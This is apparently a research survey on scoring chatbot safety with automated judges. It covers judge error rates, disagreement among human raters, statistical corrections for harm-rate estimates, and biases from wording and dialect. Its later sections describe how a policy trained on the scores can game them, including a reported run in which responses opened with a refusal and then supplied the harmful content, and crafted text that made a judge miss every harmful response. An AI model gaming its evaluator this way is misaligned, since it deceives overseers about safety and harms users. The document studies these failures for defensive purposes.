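For J = 0.71, an error of 10% and a failure probability of 5%, this comes to about 1,700 harmful and 1,700 harmless responses. If 16% of responses are harmful, people would have to label more than 10,000 randomly chosen responses to find enough harmful ones. For J = 0.2, the formula gives about 22,000 of each kind. Smaller samples may work in practice, because the formula guarantees accuracy even in the worst case.

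For their experiments, El Mansouri and colleagues made wrong answers by changing numbers in correct solutions or adding bugs to correct programs. This is an easy way to get a balanced sample, but it would be risky for safety scoring. Artificially altered responses might not resemble the harmful responses that a policy learns to write, so the evaluator's miss rate could differ between the two.

Gupta and Joshi describe another correction that needs only the rate at which the evaluator rejects good responses. A developer can estimate that rate during training by sending about 10% of the rejected responses to a second checker. For a safety evaluator, this would measure false alarms. Estimating missed harms is harder, because the second checker would have to search the much larger set of responses that passed.

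A small J makes the first correction unstable. If J is 0.1, the corrected rewards for a pass and a fail are 10 apart, but a developer who wrongly estimates J at 0.05 puts them 20 apart. In *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026), Sumyk and Kosovan used the correction to train agents that operate computers. They suggest limiting the size of the corrected rewards or ignoring verdicts in which the evaluator has little confidence. Ignoring those verdicts would not remove misses in which the evaluator is confident.

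Sumyk and Kosovan also warn that the error rates can change as the agent improves and reaches situations that were rare in the labelled sample. In the harmful-stories example, a developer who measured m = 0.10 before training would still be subtracting 0.10 when the true figure was 0.99. The corrected reward would then average 1.06 for a harmful story and 1 for a harmless answer. The developer could measure the rates again during training, but once J is negative, the correction has to reverse the reward, giving a response more for failing the check than for passing it.

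## How well the scores match human judgement

An evaluator's miss rate m and false-alarm rate f, which determine how well a safety reward works, come from comparing its verdicts with human labels for the same responses. The comparison is only as reliable as the labels, and people often disagree about whether a response is safe or helpful.

### Safety judges on labelled responses

Before training any chatbot, Lee and colleagues tested Jev on 1,609 responses from WildGuardTest, a public set of chatbot responses with human labels for harm. They chose the gate's threshold using 100 separate items. For a random pair of one harmful and one harmless response, Jev gave the harmful one the higher probability of harm about 95% of the time.

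The researchers also tested Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard. A stated confidence of 0.93 can mean different things in different models, so they compared the judges by letting each one leave its least confident 19.4% of verdicts to a second judge, the same share that Jev's gate had left undecided.

| Judge | F1 | Calibration error | Confident misses | Confident false alarms | Confident misses when 30% go to a second judge |
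|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.768 | 0.014 | 30 | 0 | 15 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.712 | 0.049 | 29 | 4 | 20 |
| WildGuard | 0.763 | 0.056 | 33 | 1 | 26 |

When the second judge takes 19.4% of the verdicts, this test shows no clear difference in how well the three judges avoid confident misses. It includes only 267 harmful responses, so Jev's true rate of confident misses could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 16%, and the difference between 29 and 33 misses means little. The gap is larger when the second judge takes 30% of the verdicts, with Jev's confident misses falling by half and WildGuard's by only a fifth.

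All of Jev's confident errors were missed harms. This is good for users with innocent questions, because Jev never confidently marked a harmless response as unsafe, but a policy trained on its scores could get undeserved reward for harmful responses.

WildGuard's calibration error was four times Jev's, although their F1 scores were almost the same. F1 depends only on which side of the threshold each response falls, so a judge can classify responses well even if its probabilities are poorly calibrated.

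A low calibration error can also hide large errors in individual bins, because each bin is weighted by the number of responses in it. Most responses in a test like this are harmless and get a probability near zero. If 2% of the responses fall in an uncertain middle bin where the probabilities are off by 30 percentage points, that bin adds only 0.006 to the calibration error.

Better calibration alone would not remove Jev's 30 confident misses. They make up 2.8% of the responses that Jev confidently passed, so a perfectly calibrated judge could give every response in that group a 2.8% probability of harm and would still let all 30 through. Removing the misses requires better discrimination, which means telling those 30 responses apart from the harmless ones in the group.

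When Lee and colleagues raised the gate's required confidence from 0.93 to 0.99, confident misses fell to 1.9% of the harmful responses, but 63% of all responses then went to the second judge. A newer version of Jev made 29 confident misses instead of 30.

### Errors that judges share

A second judge is useful only where its mistakes differ from the first judge's. Of the 30 harmful responses that Jev confidently missed, Llama Guard 3 also missed 15 and WildGuard missed 16. Llama Guard 3 confidently missed about 11% of all harmful responses, so it would have missed about three of those 30 if its errors were independent of Jev's.

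The difference matters to a developer who accepts a response only when both judges confidently pass it. If their errors were independent, Jev and Llama Guard 3 would together let through 1.2% of harmful responses. They actually let through 15 of 267, or 5.6%.

The pattern extends beyond safety. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared Jev and a similar model, Perplexity's Decider, with three low-cost language models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. All five answered the same 5,003 questions about texts that people had already rated, including chatbot replies, essays and chemistry answers.

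The researchers took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven groups of texts rated on ordered levels. Of the three language models' 252 verdicts on these 84 items, 242 (96%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. Some repetition is expected, because judges that all mark harshly will often choose the same level that is too low. To allow for this, the researchers measured how often each model gave the same wrong answer to other texts with the same question and human label, which was 50% of the time. For the Decider's confident errors, the models repeated the wrong answer in 87% of verdicts, compared with an expected 48%.

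Using higher-priced models from the same three companies as the second judge didn't solve the problem, because they repeated 95% of Jev's confident errors. When Rao and Callison-Burch simulated a gate that sent Jev's doubtful verdicts to one of the low-cost models, accuracy rose by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even with a threshold chosen on the test data. The gate saved money, since the language models cost at least 16 times as much as Jev. Pooling the judges' verdicts brought no clear gain either. These results weaken the case for Tang and colleagues' method, which assumes independent errors.

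Some of these errors may be on texts with no clear right answer. Of Jev's 72 confident errors on texts with several human raters, 62 were on texts where the raters disagreed. The other ten should still worry a developer, because every rater agreed on those texts. The confident misses on safety may also be borderline cases, since the two annotators in Lee and colleagues' later audit never both marked one as harmful. If so, the judges score borderline cases similarly to one another but differently from the majority of human raters.

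### Quality scores and human ratings

Researchers usually compare quality scores with human ratings by correlation. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the two follow a straight line, and Spearman's compares only their rank orders. Both are 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relationship.

Tang and colleagues collected 600 everyday conversations between students and chatbots, and five language-processing researchers rated them. Four large models from early 2025 (GPT-4o, Grok-3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1) reached Pearson correlations of 0.67 to 0.69 with the average ratings, but Spearman correlations of only 0.40 to 0.46. A gap like this can arise when a few very bad conversations are easy to spot and the rest are hard to rank. Tang and colleagues' own small evaluator had a Pearson correlation of 0.66 and a Spearman correlation of 0.52.

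A correlation is easier to interpret as a rate of agreement about pairs. If scores and ratings both follow bell curves with a correlation of r, then

share of pairs in the same order = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

A correlation of 0.6 means that the evaluator and the raters agree about 70% of the time on which of two random conversations is better, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement could well be lower in GRPO training, which compares responses to the same prompt, because those responses tend to be more alike than random conversations are.

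Tang and colleagues also measured agreement about pairs directly. On their everyday conversations, the four large models matched the human verdict in 65% to 68% of pairs when "equally good" was a possible answer, and in 78% to 81% when the researchers excluded ties. Much of the disagreement was therefore about whether there was a meaningful difference within a pair.

Agreement varied widely between qualities. It was highest for relevance, at 73% to 86%, and accuracy, at 75% to 86%. No large model exceeded 63% for personalisation, interactivity or conversationality, and agreement was lowest for emotionality, at 50% to 58%. An evaluator like SafeCtrl-RL's, which scores relevance and coherence, leaves out the qualities that judges rate least reliably, but a developer of a companion or counselling chatbot can't leave them out so easily.

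Large models agreed with human judgement most often on safety, at 91% to 97%, but these scores are probably weak evidence that they can detect harm. Some small models scored between 10% and 18% on the same question, far below the 33% expected from random guessing among three answers. This makes sense if the small models rarely answered "tie" and nearly all the human labels were ties, because everyday conversations seldom contain anything unsafe. The large models would then have scored well mainly by recognising that two harmless conversations were equally harmless.

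Newer judges still fall short of matching human judgement. Rao and Callison-Burch's texts include four sets of dialogue ratings from two datasets published in 2020, FED and USR. FED covers single chatbot turns and whole dialogues, while USR covers replies based on a given fact or an assigned persona. Accuracy in the table is the share of verdicts that exactly match the human label. The last two columns show averages of weighted kappa over Jev and the three low-cost language models. Weighted kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, and it penalises large differences more than small ones.

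| Dialogue ratings | Jev, accuracy | Gemini 3.8 Flash, accuracy | One rater against the others, accuracy | Judges with each other, kappa | Judges with human labels, kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FED, single turns | 56% | 61% | 64% | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| FED, whole dialogues | 49% | 57% | 65% | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| USR, replies from a fact | 62% | 66% | 62% | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| USR, replies from a persona | 56% | 61% | 73% | 0.61 | 0.50 |

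The judges agreed with each other more than with people in every row. A developer who checks one judge against another will therefore overestimate how well the judges match human judgement.

Jev and the language models also tended to score texts lower than the human raters did. A constant shift like this doesn't affect a correlation, but it matters when the threshold for accepting answers is fixed. If a judge scores everything 0.1 lower than people would, a system that requires 0.9 will accept only answers that people consider perfect.

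Jev was more accurate on three of the four dialogue sets when the researchers rounded its expected level instead of using its most likely level. On FED's single turns, accuracy rose from 56% to 67%. This supports averaging over a judge's probabilities, although the two versions of the question also differed in whether Jev could decline to answer.

A judge can also reach high accuracy without judging well, so an accuracy figure means little without a baseline. On HelpSteer2, a set of rated assistant replies, giving every reply the same level would have been right 60% of the time, more often than Jev or any of the three language models. The Decider reached 63%, but its training data included HelpSteer2 labels. On a set of long answers to everyday questions, a rule that used only whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer was right 68% of the time, and no judge did significantly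 better.

### How far people agree about safety

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) contains ratings from unusually many people for each conversation. The conversations, of up to five turns, came from people trying to provoke Google's LaMDA chatbot into unsafe answers. In one part, 123 raters in the United States, recruited from several age and ethnic groups, each rated all 350 conversations. The researchers removed 19 raters for careless work, such as giving every conversation the same label, which left 104 ratings per conversation. In the other part, each of 990 conversations has 60 to 70 ratings from raters in India and the United States.

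Raters sometimes had little to judge. In one example from the larger part, which *SimBench* (2025) reproduces, a user says they are fine and the chatbot answers, "You don't have to talk to me if you don't want to though." Raters had to decide whether this answer was unsafe for any reason, including harmful content, bias and misinformation.

Across the 350 conversations, just over 60% of ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". Raters often disagreed about which conversations were unsafe, which these totals alone don't show. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) gives an agreement coefficient, alpha, of 0.24 for this dataset, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Alpha was 0.27 for a large set of toxicity ratings and 0.44 for ratings of politeness.

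Part of the disagreement probably comes from the scoring rule. Raters answered 16 detailed questions, and a single "yes" meant the whole conversation was rated unsafe. If a rater wrongly answered "yes" 2% of the time and these errors were independent, that rater would label about 28% of harmless conversations unsafe.

People can agree much better than this. The five raters in Ivry and Watanabe's study of spoken dialogues reached an alpha of 0.85 on whether a dialogue was safe. But GPT-4o wrote the unsafe turns to fit a named kind of harm and a set severity, so few dialogues were borderline. Even so, the raters marked about 15% of the safe dialogues as unsafe, perhaps because they were listening for harm. A judge that does well on constructed examples may do much worse on the answers real chatbots give when people provoke them.

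Safety ratings also depend on who the raters are. Age, gender and ethnicity predicted the DICES safety ratings only weakly. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which a rater's moral values or individual habits predicted safety labels better than demographic group did. The paper also finds that culture still matters, even in datasets not designed to provoke cultural disagreement.

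A group's views can change the verdict on biased content while hardly affecting the average over a whole dataset. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), which studied generated images rather than dialogue, simulated panels of five raters from one group and compared them with panels of everyone else. Panels of South Asian, Latinx or Black raters flagged as biased 24 to 28 image-prompt pairs that the other panels passed as safe. Age made no large difference for violent or explicit images.

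*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three reasons why raters disagree. A rater may have misunderstood the task, for example by judging the user's message instead of the response. The rules may be ambiguous; for example, a ban on offensive language doesn't settle whether a teacher may quote a slur. Or raters may hold different values. Better instructions help with misunderstandings and clearer rules help with ambiguity, but neither will remove a difference in values.

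Asking raters for their reasons is expensive, and people often can't report them accurately. Oesterling and colleagues therefore infer each rater's unwritten rules from the labels. Their software checks a text for 483 concepts, such as ammunition, and a simple model learns which concepts lead each rater to answer "unsafe". The model treats a text as safe by default, and a concept can only count towards "unsafe". The method predicted more than 80% of the labels given by language models acting as raters. It also revealed misread instructions in the DICES dataset, as well as differences in what demographic groups treat as most serious.

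Another approach is to give raters a more specific question. *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a benchmark that covers several countries, has raters judge whether a response enables harm or illegal acts under the laws and social conditions of their own country. They can answer "unsure", and they rate cultural appropriateness separately so that a rude answer doesn't count as a dangerous one. Because the safety question depends on local laws and conditions, the same response can have different correct labels in Korea and Pakistan.

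### What an accuracy figure means when raters disagree

Suppose 60% of people would call a certain response unsafe. If three random people vote, the majority will say "unsafe" 65% of the time. With five people it's 68%, and with 104 it's about 98%. So if the labels came from three raters each, an evaluator that always gave the majority view of the whole population would appear to be only 65% accurate on such responses, and the missing 35 points would be due to the small panels, not evaluator error.

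For USR's replies based on a fact, Gemini matched the average of three human raters 66% of the time, while a single rater matched the average of the other two 62% of the time. This doesn't mean Gemini is a better judge than a person, because it was compared with an average of three ratings, which is steadier than an average of two. The human figure also depends mostly on how often all three raters agreed, since it was 100% by definition for those replies and 34% for the rest.

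Even a large panel may not give the answer that a developer wants. Google's trust and safety experts also labelled the 350 DICES conversations, and they disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of them. Only the experts called the conversation unsafe in 30% of cases, and only the crowd did in 4%. Judged by the experts' labels, an evaluator that always matched the crowd would miss about 105 unsafe conversations and wrongly flag about 14. Those counts would be reversed for an evaluator that matched the experts and was judged by the crowd's labels, so whether an evaluator looks lax or overcautious can depend on whose labels the developer uses.

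Disagreement among raters also affects calibration. If 60% of raters consider each of ten responses unsafe, a judge that gives each one a 0.6 probability of being unsafe correctly predicts the chance that a random rater would call it unsafe. But if the dataset keeps only the majority label, all ten responses count as unsafe, and the judge seems to be 40 percentage points too low.

Aroyo and colleagues argue for keeping the whole distribution of ratings. A majority label makes a 51-to-49 split look the same as a unanimous verdict, and it can leave out the views of the people a response demeans. The distribution preserves this information, and a developer can compute a majority label from it later but can't recover the distribution from the label.

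The case for majority labels is that a live system must either release a response or withhold it, so someone has to choose a cut-off anyway. A vote also filters out careless answers, whereas a distribution records them along with sincere objections. But as Oesterling and colleagues point out, a vote doesn't distinguish careless answers from sincere objections either.

On balance, storing the distribution of ratings is better because it makes the choice of cut-off visible. A developer could block a demeaning answer if 20% of raters object, and a tactless one only if 60% do. Counting opinions is the wrong method for specialised dangers. For example, most people can't recognise a wrong dose of a medicine, so a few pharmacists would judge it more reliably than a hundred random raters.

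### Estimating a harm rate with an imperfect judge

A developer often wants to know how many of a chatbot's responses are harmful and can afford human labels for only a few. A judge can label thousands more, but its errors distort the count. If θ is the true share of harmful responses, the judge flags

flag rate = (1 − m) × θ + f × (1 − θ) = f + J × θ

where J = 1 − m − f, as before. The invented evaluator with m = 0.25 and f = 0.036 would flag 17.9% of responses if 20% were harmful. A developer who had promised to stay below 20% might see a flag rate of 19% and declare success, although the true rate would be 21.6%.

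Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, turn this formula into a test. People label a small sample, which gives estimates of m and f. The formula then converts the limit L on harm into a limit on the flag rate, a = f + J × L. Because the estimates are uncertain, the test lowers that limit by a safety margin:

required flag rate = a − z × √( a(1 − a)/n + L² × m(1 − m)/n₁ + (1 − L)² × f(1 − f)/n₀ )

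Here n is the number of responses that only the judge has labelled, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of harmful and harmless responses in the human-labelled sample. With z = 1.645, a chatbot that exceeds the limit has about a 5% chance of passing. Suppose the invented evaluator's error rates come from 160 harmful and 840 harmless responses, and it then labels another 10,000. For a limit of 20%, the required flag rate is 16.3% instead of 17.9%. Most of this margin comes from the human-labelled sample, so having the judge label 10,000 more responses would barely reduce it.

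The judge may not be worth using at all. For large samples, Feng and colleagues prove that their test is more likely to clear a safe chatbot than a test on the human labels alone only if

J² > [ L² × m(1 − m)/θ + (1 − L)² × f(1 − f)/(1 − θ) ] / [ θ(1 − θ) ]

For the invented evaluator and a true harm rate of 16%, the left side is 0.51 and the right side is 0.54, so the developer would do slightly better to ignore the judge and count the harmful responses among the 1,000 that people had labelled. A judge that misses 5% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones passes easily, with 0.86 on the left and 0.20 on the right.

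The extra data can hurt because the test uses the human labels only to measure the judge's errors, not to estimate the harm rate directly. Prediction-powered inference, an older family of methods, corrects the judge's average by the average gap between human and judge labels. In Feng and colleagues' experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and chatbot safety, it usually detected safe models more often than their test did. They defend their test as a way to learn how good the judge is and whether to replace it.

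Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, use all the data together. They look for the values of θ, m and f that make the observed counts most probable, both in the sample with human and judge labels and in the large set with judge labels only. This method is called maximum likelihood. With N human labels and n further judge labels, the variance of the estimated harm rate is approximately

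θ(1 − θ)/N × (1 − ρ² × n/(N + n))

where ρ is the correlation between the human and judge labels. The first factor is the variance from human labels alone, and the second is the saving from the judge. For the invented evaluator at a harm rate of 16%, ρ² is 0.54. Adding 10,000 judge labels to 1,000 human ones then gives the precision of about 1,960 human labels. Unlimited judge labels would bring this to about 2,160 and no further. A judge of this quality can roughly double the value of the human labels, but it can't replace them.

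To estimate more accurately from few human labels, Shen and colleagues restrict m and f to ranges computed from the human-labelled sample. Each range has a 75% chance of containing the true value. For the invented evaluator, m would have to lie between about 21% and 29%. These limits prevent implausible estimates but risk a small bias if the true value lies outside the range. In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, the average squared error was up to about 9% lower than with the best methods without such limits.

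When the researchers also grouped responses by the judge's confidence and estimated the rates separately in each group, the gain exceeded 30% in some tests with few human labels. This fits the evidence that a judge makes more errors on some kinds of responses than on others. The mathematical analysis covers only fixed values of m and f, so only the experiments support using ranges computed from the same labels.

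For a fairly safe chatbot, the false-alarm rate is the most important error rate to measure accurately. Suppose a judge flags 3% of responses and misses a quarter of the harmful ones. If the false-alarm rate is 2%, the estimated harm rate is 1.4%. If the false-alarm rate is 2.5%, the estimate drops to 0.7%. An error of half a percentage point in the miss rate would change the estimate by only about 0.01 percentage points.

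Both methods treat the human label as correct, and Feng and colleagues call disagreement between people an unsolved problem. In DICES, the experts' harm rate was 26 points higher than the crowd's. Either group's labels would give a statistically valid result, but the two results would contradict each other. Collecting more labels from the same group would make its result more precise without resolving the contradiction.

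### When the responses change

Statistical corrections also require the human-labelled responses to resemble those to which the developer applies the result. A fixed test set can meet this condition only for the models that wrote its responses. A judge may also have been trained on a public test set's labels, as the Decider was on those of HelpSteer2.

Training a policy on the scores breaks the condition by design, as in the example of the harmful stories. Jev confidently misses 11% of the harmful responses in WildGuardTest, but the rate would be higher on the trained policy's responses if training removed mainly the harm that Jev catches.

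A test on a fixed set can't show which outcome occurs, because none of its responses come from a policy trained to score well with the judge. Lee and colleagues therefore also scored new responses during training.

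## What moves a score when the content stays the same

An evaluator can agree with human labels for the wrong reason. Suppose that 80% of the safe responses in a test set contain an apology, because chatbots often apologise when they refuse, and that only 10% of the harmful ones do. If half the responses are safe, an evaluator that only checked for apologies would be 85% accurate. It would be far less accurate on a chatbot that refuses without apologising, but nobody could tell that from the 85% figure.

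A controlled experiment can show whether a judge's scores depend on surface features. Researchers change one such feature of a response, such as its opening words or layout, while keeping its harm or usefulness the same, and then compare the scores. If the content stayed the same, a consistent difference must come from the feature they changed. A model may alter the content when it rewrites a response, so people should relabel the rewritten version. The researchers also need to know how much the scores vary when nothing changes.

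### Apologies, length and style

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, asked eleven language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, which of two responses was safer. In their first test, each pair consisted of a response and an altered copy, so the right answer was always a tie. When the copy had an apologetic opening, nine models preferred it, by net margins of 39 to 97 percentage points. Command R preferred the original by 49 points, and Command R Plus was almost neutral.

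The second test compared responses from two different chatbots. Adding the apology to all of one chatbot's responses changed its win rate by at most 15 points, probably because the judges now had real differences to consider. Rewording responses at greater length without changing their meaning shifted the win rate by less than 2.5 points. Adding a made-up source lowered it by up to 8 points with some judges. Repeating the same comparisons changed win rates by less than 1 point, so the larger shifts were not noise.

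Larger models generally agreed with human labels more often than smaller ones but weren't consistently more robust. A panel of three judges, chosen partly because they had opposite biases, reduced the effects without removing them.

*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested judges that score one response at a time. A language model rewrote 100 responses, half of them harmful, as bullet points, news reports or stories. Human annotators relabelled the rewritten versions, and their labels matched the original labels in 99% to 100% of cases. The table gives Youden's index, J, for the original responses and for the stories.

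| Judge | Missed harm | False alarms | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% → 36% | 22% → 14% | 0.66 → 0.50 |
| ShieldGemma | 50% → 70% | 10% → 4% | 0.40 → 0.26 |
| WildGuard | 2% → 12% | 12% → 6% | 0.86 → 0.82 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% → 2% | 12% → 18% | 0.84 → 0.80 |

The HarmBench classifier and ShieldGemma became clearly worse at telling harmful responses from harmless ones. WildGuard mostly became more lenient, missing more harm but raising fewer false alarms, so a stricter threshold might recover much of the loss. Each response accounts for two percentage points in these columns, so Llama Guard 3's changes are too small to interpret, as is the slight improvement all four judges showed on bullet points.

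Eiras and colleagues added text that, unlike these rewrites, was designed to mislead the judges. WildGuard, which had been the most accurate of the four on the original responses, then failed to flag any of the harmful ones.

### Why one judge hardly moved

Lee and colleagues found almost no effect of this kind in Jev. They appended an opinion, an appeal to authority or a claim of safety to 801 harmful responses (apparently three versions of each of the 267 in their test set). At most 1.7% of Jev's verdicts of "harmful" flipped, and none of the confident ones did.

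The results conflict less than they seem to. None of the three additions was an apology, and appeals to authority didn't improve the verdicts of Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's judges either. Lee and colleagues also placed their additions at the end of the response, whereas the apology came first. They instructed Jev, in the question, to ignore claims of safety, which is probably the easiest protection to add.

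The two studies also measured different things. A verdict flips only if the probability of harm crosses 0.5. If an added sentence lowered that probability from 0.95 to 0.85, the verdict would stay the same, but a reward of 1 minus the probability would triple from 0.05 to 0.15. Counting flipped verdicts wouldn't detect such shifts, which would change the advantages in GRPO. The low flip rate is therefore better evidence that Jev works as a filter than that it works as a source of reward.

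### Dialect and words for groups

Research on bias in toxicity scores began before chatbots had safety judges. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reviews the founding studies. In 2018, Dixon and colleagues showed that a classifier can wrongly treat a group's name as a sign of toxicity if the name appears mostly in abusive training examples. A year later, Sap and colleagues found that models trained on widely used hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Davidson and colleagues found bias in the same direction in classifiers trained on five Twitter datasets. In 2021, Dias Oliva and colleagues reported that a popular scoring service rated the accounts of many prominent drag queens as more toxic than those of white nationalists, partly because it scored playful insults as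 if they were sincere.

Comparing tweets by different people doesn't hold the content fixed, so some of these gaps could reflect what people wrote about. Sap and colleagues avoided this problem in another experiment, where annotators who were told a tweet's likely dialect were less likely to label it offensive. This suggests that the models had learned part of the bias from human labels.

To test whether current guard models still react to words more than to meaning, Sabadin and colleagues used harmless texts that share vocabulary with hate speech, such as mentions of minority groups, replies that quote hate to oppose it, and slurs that a group has reclaimed. They also used hateful statements that contain no slurs, swearing or explicit insults. The table gives the English results, with J calculated from the two error rates.

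| System | Harmless texts flagged | Implicit hate missed | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 53% | 61% | −0.13 |
| Toxicity classifier | 52% | 42% | 0.06 |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 41% | 15% | 0.44 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 26% | 9% | 0.65 |
| PolyGuard | 61% | 1% | 0.39 |

The guard models are much better than the older kinds of system, but even the best of them flags a quarter of the harmless texts. PolyGuard's low J is partly due to its threshold, since it ranked hateful texts above harmless ones slightly more reliably than the larger Qwen3Guard. Individual native speakers had a balanced accuracy of 99% on the English set (the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless texts), but that set included only texts on which most annotators agreed.

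Results were worse in some other languages. In Arabic, PolyGuard flagged 69% of the harmless texts, more than in any other language, and missed 16% of the implicit hate. The larger Qwen3Guard missed 63% of implicit hate in Arabic and 77% in Hindi written in Latin script. Qwen3Guard flagged fewer harmless texts in Hindi than in any other language, so developers who measured only false alarms would have thought it worked best for Hindi speakers.

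These figures may overstate the guard models' errors in normal use. Sabadin and colleagues submitted each text as if a user had sent it to a chatbot. The models apply a broad safety policy to such requests and were not built to moderate hate speech. All three researchers also have ties to a company that develops an alternative approach, though the texts and models they used are publicly available for others to check.

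Their test covers words for groups but not dialect. *How AI Fails* (2025) reports a systematic dialect bias in an automated toxicity model that changing the threshold does not remove, because the model flags one group more at every setting. That model is not a guard model, so it remains unclear how much current guard models penalise African American English.

### Surface features and quality scores

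Dialect also affects the quality scores that reward models give. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on paired texts in African American Language and White Mainstream English. The models matched human preferences about 4% less often on the African American Language versions and often gave those versions lower scores. A policy trained on such a reward model could learn to avoid the dialect even when a user writes in it.

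Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant cite earlier studies in which judges of answer quality favoured longer answers and, when comparing two, usually preferred the first. The preference for length is weaker evidence of bias, because the longer answers in those studies could also contain more information and deserve a higher score. Favouring the first answer is an error, since swapping two answers changes neither. Order also affects safety comparisons, where it shifted win rates by up to 29 points. Judging each pair in both orders and averaging the results largely corrects this. A judge that scores one response at a time, like those of Orme and colleagues or Lee and colleagues, doesn't have this problem.

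Length can also raise a score through arithmetic alone. DeepEval's relevancy metric gives an answer 0.80 if four of its five statements are relevant. If the chatbot splits each relevant statement into two shorter ones, eight of nine are relevant and the score rises to 0.89, even though the answer contains no new information.

Mathematics allows the strictest test because researchers can prove that two answers are equivalent. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of four configurations of widely used answer checkers. The checkers accepted between 54% and 95% of rewrites that were mathematically identical to the correct answer, depending on the configuration.

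### The question put to the judge

Rewording the judge's instructions can also change a score. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote twelve versions of a judge's instructions with the same definition of harm, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 use each version to judge six chatbots' responses to 400 harmful requests. DeepSeek V3's measured rate of harmful responses ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across the versions. Most of this range came from wording, since versions with the same structure and the same type of role description still differed by up to 20.1 percentage points.

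Harm rates for hate and violence varied less than the headline result suggests. Copyright requests made up a quarter of the set, and their harm rate varied by 39.6 points, while no other category varied by more than 5.4. The rate for harassment did not vary at all, but this is weak evidence of stability because the judge found no harmful responses in that category. Zhang had no human labels, so we can't tell from the study which wording was most accurate.

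A judge may ignore even a clear definition of safety. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) gave 13 judges altered safety policies, such as one that treated any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. The new policies should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts on their multilingual test set, but the judges changed only about 5%. Removing the policy barely changed accuracy under the standard definition, which suggests that the judges relied on what they learned in training.

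When the researchers replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "class 1" and "class 2" and didn't mention safety, the judges followed the altered policies more than twice as well. The judges could evidently apply the rules, but the familiar labels interfered. A judge given an unusual definition, such as SafeCtrl-RL's rule that hate can target any "identifiable" group, may likewise apply the ordinary meaning of the term instead.

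*Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free* (Sun, Shi and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of the answer names. Judges were given 1,200 business questions with two answers, each with a name and a written definition, and the names were then swapped. If "yes" had meant that a person should inspect a case, it now meant that no inspection was needed. A judge that follows the definitions should answer with the other name, which keeps its decision the same. Jev changed its decision on 32.5% of the questions when the names were "yes" and "no", and on 2.1% when they were 0 and 1. Laya, an open model of the same type, changed its decision on 76.9% with "yes" and "no" and on 6.5% with 0 and 1.

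Neutral names therefore seem safer for yes-or-no questions, and they didn't reduce Jev's accuracy. But on questions with three to sixteen options, replacing the original names with letters cut Laya's accuracy from 56% to 28%. Lee and colleagues avoided the conflict by defining "true" and "false" to match their ordinary meanings.

Judges can also give contradictory answers to related questions. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) asked each judge whether a label applied to a text and, separately, whether it did not apply. The two probabilities should add up to 1. Jev's sums were off by 0.064 on average, about five times what random variation between repeated calls would produce. Qwen3.8-27B's were off by 0.293 when its scores came from the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the first word, the usual way to get a score from a guard model. In 196 of 480 pairs, it rejected both the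 statement and its negation.

Jev erred towards "yes". Its answers to a question and its opposite added up to 1.054 on average, instead of 1. If it did the same on safety questions, asking "Is this safe?" would give an average safety score 0.054 higher than asking "Is this harmful?" and subtracting the answer from 1. Li and colleagues used medical and language-inference questions, so we don't know how large the gap is for safety. A gap of 0.054 would matter under a formula as steep as SafeCtrl-RL's.

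### What a policy could learn to exploit

A policy generates the wording of its responses, so it could learn to exploit any effect that wording has on the score, including the effects of apologetic openings, storytelling, layout, length and dialect. It could also learn to avoid naming minority groups if the evaluator flags harmless mentions of them. That would lower the false-alarm rate but make responses worse for users who ask about those groups.

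A policy would easily learn to apologise, because chatbots already do so often. An apology usually accompanies a real refusal, so at first the evaluator's preference for apologies would mostly reward safe behaviour. But the policy could then learn to keep the apology and drop the refusal. Lee and colleagues saw signs of this when they trained a policy with WildGuard as the judge. Late in training, some responses opened with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for.

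A policy can't change the judge's instructions, the names of the answers or whether the judge's question contains a "not". It also can't exploit the order of two responses if the developer randomises it. But the wording of the question still affects which responses the judge wrongly passes, and a policy can learn to write more of those. Rewording the question during training may therefore replace one set of exploitable errors with another.

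## What happens when a model is trained on the scores

Lee and colleagues trained two chatbots on a safety judge's scores and tracked the harmful responses that the judge confidently passed. The chatbots were small open models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each run lasted 300 GRPO steps and drew on a pool of 12,000 prompts. Of these, 40% asked for something harmful, 30% were borderline and 30% were ordinary requests. They ran each main set-up twice with different random seeds.

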